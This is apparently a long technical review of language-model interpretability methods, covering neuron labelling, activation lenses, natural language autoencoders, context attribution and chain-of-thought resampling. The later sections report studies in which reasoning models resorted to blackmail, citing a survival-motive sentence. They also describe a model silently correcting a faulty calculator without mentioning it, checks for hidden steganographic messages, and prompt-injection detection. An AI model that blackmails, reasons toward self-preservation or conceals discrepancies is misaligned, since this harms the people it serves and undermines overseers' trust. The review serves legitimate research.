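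Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations (its two poles) separately raises the share of units that respond to only one concept. For example, if a neuron activates positively for shipwrecks and negatively for tax law, each pole responds to one concept, but a researcher who counted whole neurons would call the neuron polysemantic.

The estimate also depends on how an auditor treats weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general. An auditor could call this one job or several. An automated tool had also given this neuron some unrelated jobs, but the tool had looked only at the preceding text, and in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage varies with such thresholds and calls it a rough guide. For strong activations in the small samples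 he examined more closely, he puts the share without arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

News reports set the 90% beside the 1.7% that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the two aren't comparable, and the details bear this out:

| Year | Model | What counted as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with an automatic explanation that predicted their activations well enough | 1.7% |
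| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports, is the most informative. GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% can't come from newer models having neurons that are easier to interpret. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, because the margin with 500 neurons is about 4 points. Better tools explain part of the rise, and an easier criterion probably explains part too, since a neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can predict how active it will be on each token. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 test would show how much each contributes.

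Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a related objection. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Others doubt that readable neurons would be enough to understand the model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

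A middle position is to accept that some neurons have several meanings and describe each meaning separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups and writes one explanation per group. This avoids giving a mixed neuron a single label, but someone still has to decide when texts differ enough to belong in separate groups.

### Tests since October

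Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of these judgements with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those networks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. So the weak activations that make neurons look messy seem to matter little for predicting text, at least on average.

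Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A description as vague as "sport" would pick out the right passages for a neuron that responds only to penalty kicks. In a harder test, the language model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the model being studied repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that model uses. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

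A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still do the same thing in each. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it didn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute one concept on one text and an unrelated one on another.

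The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle than working out what each one means. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the post, inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left intact one network that processes every token. When that network is counted, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

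Even if all those 286,000 neurons had correct labels, the shop's engineer would still have to find out which ones the "Yes" depended on. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with others. However, a single answer may depend on far fewer neurons than are needed to predict text in general. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful.

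## Translating activations into words

Researchers have to label neurons and dictionary features, but other methods turn an activation directly into words. The simplest methods apply the model's output layer to the activation and produce a ranked list of vocabulary items. The most elaborate ones train a second language model to describe the activation in sentences. Sentences are easier to understand than lists, but they can contain detailed claims that are false.

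### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's last step, rescaling and multiplying by the output matrix $W_U$, to the residual stream $x_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}(\text{norm}(x_\ell)\, W_U)$$

This gives every vocabulary item a score, as if the model had skipped its remaining layers. It works fairly well in late layers, because the residual stream is close to its final value by then.

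Earlier layers may store the same information in different directions. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and $W_U$ took the score for "table" from the first and the score for "spider" from the second. If layer 20 stored "spider" in the first number and later layers moved it to the second, applying $W_U$ to an activation of (3, 0) at layer 20 would give "table" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0.

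In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied several lenses to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to think of Mars and then of its colour. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but its top entries before about 58% of the model's depth were meaningless, such as "vah" and "valea".

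The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}(\text{norm}(x_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. In the two-number example, training could set $A_\ell$ to move the first number to the second position.

But this training also rewards the lens for predicting the final output early. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a tuned lens does best if it shows "8" at every layer, even where the model has only computed "spider". On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" instead of "Mars" from 38% of the depth onward. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

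### What the Jacobian lens averages

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how the later layers transform an activation instead of training a correction. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes when one number at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. The lens uses the average of these tables:

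$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}(\text{norm}(x_\ell J_\ell)\, W_U)$$

The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, every position $t$ in them, and the effects on position $t$ itself and on every later position $t'$. In the two-number example, suppose the later layers shrink the first number to a fifth and also add its full value to the second:

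$$J_\ell = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The activation (3, 0) then becomes (0.6, 3), and "spider" correctly gets the higher score.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in any one text. Strengthening the "France" direction would make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" and "French" more likely in a sentence about languages. Across many texts, these specific effects should largely cancel out, leaving the general tendency to mention France.

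A high score therefore means that the activation would, in a typical context, make the model more likely to output that word now or later. The softmax makes the scores add up to 1, but they aren't probabilities for the next word. The J-lens was worse than the other two lenses at predicting the next word. It is also a linear approximation to a non-linear network, so it may be wrong for a text in which the later layers behave unusually.

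To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept, such as "spider", that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses. Every concept in this comparison was a single vocabulary item, which is what lenses handle best.

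### The J-space

The J-lens assigns every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, a column of $J_\ell W_U$. The vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough word directions can match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors you can make by adding a few word directions, usually at most 25, in non-negative amounts. An activation's J-space part is the closest such vector, and the rest is the remainder. The word directions resemble a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that they come from the vocabulary.

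The J-space part explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained. The lens therefore doesn't describe most of the variation in the model's activations.

To test whether this small part matters, the researchers swapped the amounts of two concepts in an activation. If an activation contains 3 units of the "soccer" direction and 0.5 of the "rugby" direction, the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After the swap, the model answered "rugby".

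That result is partly built into the method, because the lens looks for directions that make the model say a word. The spider question is a better test, since neither "spider" nor "ant" is the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the depth. This suggests that later layers worked out the new answer from the new animal, and that the effect didn't come only from some "6" already contained in the "ant" direction.

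The researchers also built vectors for concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about each concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each separately:

| Swap | Naming an item the model thought of | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the J-lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
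| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | No effect | 6% |

In the middle column, a swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's five most likely outputs. On the two-step questions, the new answer must be the most likely one. The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance of the vectors for naming, and roughly 10% to 15% for the two-step questions. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. This comparison is the best evidence that the J-space has a special role, because both parts come from the same vector.

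### What the lens shows and what it misses

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, highlights a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps were less successful in the full test, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. They produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 53% at double strength.

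Results were best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the directions for words such as "seven". Either would be a problem for the shop's engineer, because the kettle answer depends on comparing 40 with 30.

However, the lens can show some arithmetic that the model does without writing it out. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" was the top word across a range of layers. The model has limited control over what appears in the lens. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction, and merely mentioning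 a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it.

A word shown by the lens may also have no effect on what the model does. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, but the model used that representation only to answer the question about authors.

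Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right point, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, the count appeared in the lens, and changing it changed the model's answer. So if "late" doesn't appear in the lens, an engineer can't conclude that the model failed to work out that the kettle's return was late.

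To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage, but translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

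The researchers interpret this as a divide between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. Part of the divide may instead be between producing an answer and choosing one. Performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, but not on multiple-choice questions that also test factual knowledge. The maths results fit the researchers' interpretation better. Removing the J-space harmed performance on school maths problems less when the model wrote out its steps, as expected if the written steps replaced information it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

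Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and Neuronpedia hosts the lens for open models, so other researchers can test the method on those models. But only Anthropic can repeat the interventions on Claude. Earlier work by Li and colleagues provides some support. They used the logit lens to find the intermediate concept in two-step questions, then changed it to redirect the answers.

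The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in the middle layers some top words make no sense. The lens also has no entry for a word that the tokenizer splits, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, using average activations from passages that each word would naturally complete. It handled long words about as well as short ones but, like the tuned lens, sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

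### Asking a model about an activation

A list of words doesn't show how the words are related. If the lens lists "late", "refund" and "not" just before the chatbot answers, the model may represent "late, so not eligible for a refund" or "not late, so eligible for a refund". Only a phrase or sentence could tell these apart.

One way to get a sentence from an activation is to have a language model describe it. Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, takes an activation from one text and inserts it while a model processes another prompt, such as "Describe the following: X", where it replaces the activation at "X". The model's continuation is the description. This needs no training, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that training a model for the task works much better.

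Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Training them requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find. Pan and colleagues solved this by starting conversations with an instruction that sets some property of what follows. In the shop example, a researcher could instruct a model to play an annoyed customer, save activations from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer "annoyed" when asked about the customer's mood. Karvonen and colleagues, who named activation oracles, found that the oracles did better if they were first trained to reconstruct text from activations.

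Researchers can train an oracle only on cases where they know the answer, and it has to generalise from these to the questions they actually want to ask. The question can also contain a hint. If the engineer asks whether the model noticed that the return was late, the oracle can write a plausible "yes" without using the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10%. When given a question about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up, unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so more varied training might reduce these problems.

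### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried information about the activation, so an NLA doesn't need questions with known answers.

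Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair as follows:

1. They run a large collection of texts through the model and save activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. For some of these texts, Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short account of what a language model would probably be considering at the end of the text. The verbalizer learns to produce these accounts from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the accounts.
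3. For a new activation $x$, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each description $z$ into an activation $R(z)$.
4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions with the smallest errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.
5. They repeat the last two steps with more activations.

The error and the usual measure of success, the fraction of variance explained, are

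$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Claude's accounts alone typically brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the later steps raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This error does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In early experiments without Claude's accounts, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE rose. The accounts give the verbalizer a readable style to start from, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from that style.

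An NLA also takes a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the training that followed the initial accounts took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Do the descriptions improve with training?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew what information an activation should contain. The descriptions generally became more useful during training, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so most of that ability existed before reconstruction training began.

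They acknowledge that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare NLAs, but they can't show that an observer learns more from an NLA than from reading the prompt.

A description may repeat or extend the prompt without revealing how the model processed it. Like a powerful probe, a verbalizer could infer that the kettle's return is late even if the chatbot never did. The risk is greater with a verbalizer than with a probe because a verbalizer is a full language model and can infer far more on its own.

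The researchers also checked the descriptions for steganography, meaning information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader can't see. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the verbalizer apparently wasn't relying on particular words or their order.

### False descriptions that still work

Even a description with no hidden code can be false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a baking recipe" for every text about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to turn that description into an activation about dogs. The reconstruction could be excellent. Translating the description into French wouldn't expose the problem, because its meaning would stay the same.

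The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this. Its authors used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, once with Claude's usual accounts as a starting point and once with accounts that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the claims in each NLA's descriptions with the original text:

| | Normal accounts | False accounts |
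|---|---|---|
| FVE before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false accounts reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA's claims also became less plausible during training, while its reconstructions improved. A high FVE is therefore very weak evidence that the sentences in a description are true.

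Part of the explanation may be that a few correct details account for most of the FVE. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when it made everything else up. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each normal account, which describes the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training does remove some kinds of false content. When researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reconstruction training. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, but a false claim that varies with the text still can.

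These experiments used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard set-up. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. According to the post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, as were 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA.

### Checking a description

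An engineer can check claims about the prompt by reading the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They recommend trusting repeated themes over specific details.

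These results apply only to claims about the text. Nothing in the prompt can confirm a claim that the model "suspects the customer is lying", and such a claim may be less reliable than one about the topic. Repetition is also weaker evidence here, because a verbalizer could make the same wrong inference at every token.

Interventions can test such claims more directly. The engineer edits the description, has the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and adds the difference $\Delta$ to the model's own activation:

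$$x' = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a carrot, a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made matching changes to related words, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. The vector may simply have promoted words related to mice, whether or not the model had a plan.

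In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They edited the description of the model's activations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting vector made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random one did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the vector changed how the model represented the reward. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public service.

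A description is also more credible when another method supports it, especially one that can't produce a made-up explanation. In one case, a faulty calculator returned 492 to Opus 4.6, which reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the calculator. A graph of the features that contributed to the answer supported this, because it included a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the calculator returned its result.

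Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the content is obvious from the prompt. If a customer asks for a refund, a J-lens, a feature dictionary and an NLA may all produce "refund", but they would do so whatever answer the model was about to give. In the kettle example, the engineer would want them to agree on something the prompt doesn't state, such as the model treating 40 days as within the limit.

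Suppose the NLA's description contains that claim. The engineer could change "within the limit" to "past the limit", add the resulting vector, and find that the chatbot now answers "No". The vector might represent lateness, or it might just make "No" more likely. To find out which, she could add the same vector while the chatbot answers "Is this return late?". The answer should move towards "Yes" if the vector represents lateness, and towards "No" if it only makes "No" more likely.

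## Which parts of the prompt and the training data an output depends on

The shop's engineer can also investigate the "Yes" without touching the model's activations, by changing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. An output depends on part of a text if a different text in its place would have led to a different output. Every claim of dependence therefore compares the actual text with some alternative. For a prompt $x$, an altered prompt $x'$ and an output $y$, the effect of the change is

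$$\text{effect} = \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x')$$

The result can vary a lot with the alternative. Suppose the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is 0.665. With invented numbers, three ways of removing "keys" could have these effects:

| Altered text | Probability of "are" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0.03 | 3.10 |
| The doors to the cabinet | 0.66 | 0.01 |
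| The to the cabinet | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Replacing "keys" with "key" changes the output a lot, but replacing it with "doors" hardly changes it. Both results are correct, because the output depends on the noun being plural but hardly on which noun it is. The effect of deleting the word is harder to interpret, since some of it may come from the broken grammar. A developer can reduce this problem by training the model on texts with gaps, which the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires.

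### Scores from gradients

Deleting every word in turn takes one forward pass per word. Gradients give a score for every token at once, for about the cost of a few forward passes. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, a common score is

$$g_i = \left\| \frac{\partial \ln p(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i} \right\|_1$$

where the double bars add up the absolute values of the entries. This score answers the question of how sensitive the output is to a very small change in the token's embedding. No actual word corresponds to such a small change, and a word that decides the answer can have a gradient of zero. Suppose an output $f$ rises with the strength $s$ of a word until $s = 1$ and then stays flat. At $s = 2$ the gradient is zero, although removing the word would lower $f$ from 1 to 0.

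Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $e'$, such as embeddings made of zeros, to the actual embeddings $e$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(e' + \alpha(e - e'))}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. The scores of all tokens add up to $f(e) - f(e')$, so they divide the difference in $f$ between the prompt and the baseline among the tokens. A different baseline can produce different scores. Most points along the path don't correspond to any text.

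### When either of two sentences is enough

Suppose the shop has fixed its chatbot, which now refuses to take back the kettle. The 30-day limit appears in both the system prompt and the retrieved policy, and either sentence is enough to make the chatbot refuse. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the chatbot refuses when the prompt contains only the sentences in the set $S$, and 0 otherwise. Deleting either sentence alone leaves $v$ at 1, so both get a deletion score of zero. An engineer who relied on these scores would wrongly conclude that the limit had no effect.

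Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this differently. They add the sentences to the prompt one at a time and record how much $v$ changes when each arrives. A sentence's value is its average change over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $n$ sentences,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the example, whichever sentence is added first raises $v$ from 0 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. Each sentence is added first in half of the orders, so each has a value of one half.

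Now suppose two sentences are both necessary, such as the one with the delivery date and the only one with the limit. The table compares the scores each sentence gets in the two cases. The method in the last row deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results.

| Score | Question it answers | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Does the answer change if only this sentence is missing? | 0 | 1 |
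| Keeping only this sentence | Is this sentence enough without the other? | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | How much does it change the answer, on average, over all orders of adding sentences? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression | How much does it change the answer, on average, if every other sentence has a 50% chance of being present? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values show that both sentences matter, but not whether they duplicate or complement each other. Combining deletion with keeping only one sentence does show this. Shapley values and regression scores differ once there are more copies. With ten copies of the limit, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Each copy's regression score is only 1/512, because a copy matters only when all nine others are missing.

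### ContextCite

Exact Shapley values require every subset of the sentences, and a text of 98 sentences has about $3 \times 10^{29}$ subsets. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use regression to make do with far fewer:

1. They create 32 or more versions of the context, deleting each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, they compute the probability $p$ that the model gives to its original answer.
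3. They fit a linear model in which $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fit includes a penalty on $\sum_i |w_i|$, which sets most weights to zero, so 32 versions are enough to estimate 98 weights if only a few sentences matter. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and their effects were nearly additive. The effects of redundant sentences aren't additive, so in the refund example a linear model fitted directly to $v$ predicts 1.25 when both sentences are present, although $v$ can't exceed 1.

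ContextCite looks for sentences that caused an answer, whether or not they support it. If the chatbot misread the return policy and promised a refund, the policy would be a cause of the "Yes" but would not support it. This helps find prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document for a model to follow. When such an attack succeeded, the injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

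### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores' faithfulness in two ways. They first deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They then deleted random sets of sentences and compared the answer's actual probability each time with the sum of the remaining sentences' scores. The rank correlation between the two is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). With 32 versions of the prompt, ContextCite did at least as well as gradients, attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

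Both tests delete text and measure probabilities, so they favour methods that work the same way. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, also measured whether the model still answered correctly. On Qwen3-32B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.90 on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, while TracLLM, a method designed for long contexts, had 0.67. TracLLM did better on cybersecurity questions with six passages each. Keeping only the three passages it ranked highest preserved all of the accuracy gained from the context, compared with 78% for ContextCite's top three. But removing TracLLM's top three lost only 44% of the gain, evidently because the other passages contained much of the same information.

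A model's weights can also contain information that is in the prompt, and editing the prompt doesn't remove it from the weights. When Trinh and colleagues trained the models further on material that included some of the passages, the rankings changed considerably. Their agreement with the earlier rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also adapted the methods to distinguish passages in the training material from new ones, but the best result was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

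If a model would give the same answer without a passage, the passage's correct deletion score is zero. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage which supports the answer should keep its high score even if the model already knows the content, but this is debatable. An operator who mistakenly reads zero as "irrelevant" could discard a document that a person needs to verify the answer.

Long contexts make deletion slower and redundancy a bigger problem. Deleting 1,024 paragraphs one at a time takes 1,024 forward passes. TracLLM needs fewer because it combines deletion with a search. A simple search could delete each half of the document in turn, continue with the half whose deletion changes the output, and reach a single paragraph after about 20 passes. But if both halves state the 30-day limit, deleting either one has no effect, so there is no basis for choosing which half to search next.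 The six passages in the cybersecurity test had at most 500 tokens each, so the results don't show how well these methods work on contexts of 100,000 tokens.

### Resampling a chain of thought

In a reasoning model, the answer also depends on text that the model has just written. Deleting a sentence from a finished chain of thought leaves all the later sentences in place, including any that repeat it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model write everything after that point again. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with it and 100 from just before it, and kept those of the second kind in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the two distributions of final answers:

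$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a) \ln \frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distributions are the same. If the answer is 19 in 80% of the continuations with a sentence and 30% of those without it, and 20 in the rest, the sentence's importance is 0.58.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, missed this sentence's effect because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Across 20 chains of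 thought, plans and changes of direction had more effect than calculations, which often only carried out an earlier plan. The main results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and ten maths problems.

A model may also write a removed idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the sentences about survival didn't cause the decision, but weaker evidence that a survival motive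 didn't, because a threat in the prompt could influence the plan without the model mentioning survival.

Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences, such as ones expressing doubt, had little effect on the decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at the same point had much larger effects. So when a handwritten edit leaves the answer unchanged, as in some of Lanham and colleagues' tests, the model may simply have ignored text that didn't fit.

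Resampling can also reveal the influence of a hint that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues took 40 such chains of thought and had the model continue from longer and longer openings of each, without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, rather than at any single sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

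The main drawback is the amount of computation. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences on average, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence means generating an average of 14,400 per chain. AttriCoT, a method from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), needs only about one forward pass per sentence. It deletes each sentence in turn, keeps the rest of the text fixed, and fits a linear model to the changes in the log-probability of every later sentence. On four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, its scores predicted the effects of deletions better than the scores from an earlier method that masks sentences. AttriCoT shows which earlier sentences made a given sentence likely, but it doesn't show whether the model would have reached another answer without them.

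Much of a chain of thought may come after the model has settled on its answer, and so have little effect on that answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) stopped five reasoning models after each step and asked for a trial answer. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. These figures probably overstate how early the models settled, because a trial answer can match by luck, and a model can switch to a different answer and then return to the first.

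### Influence functions

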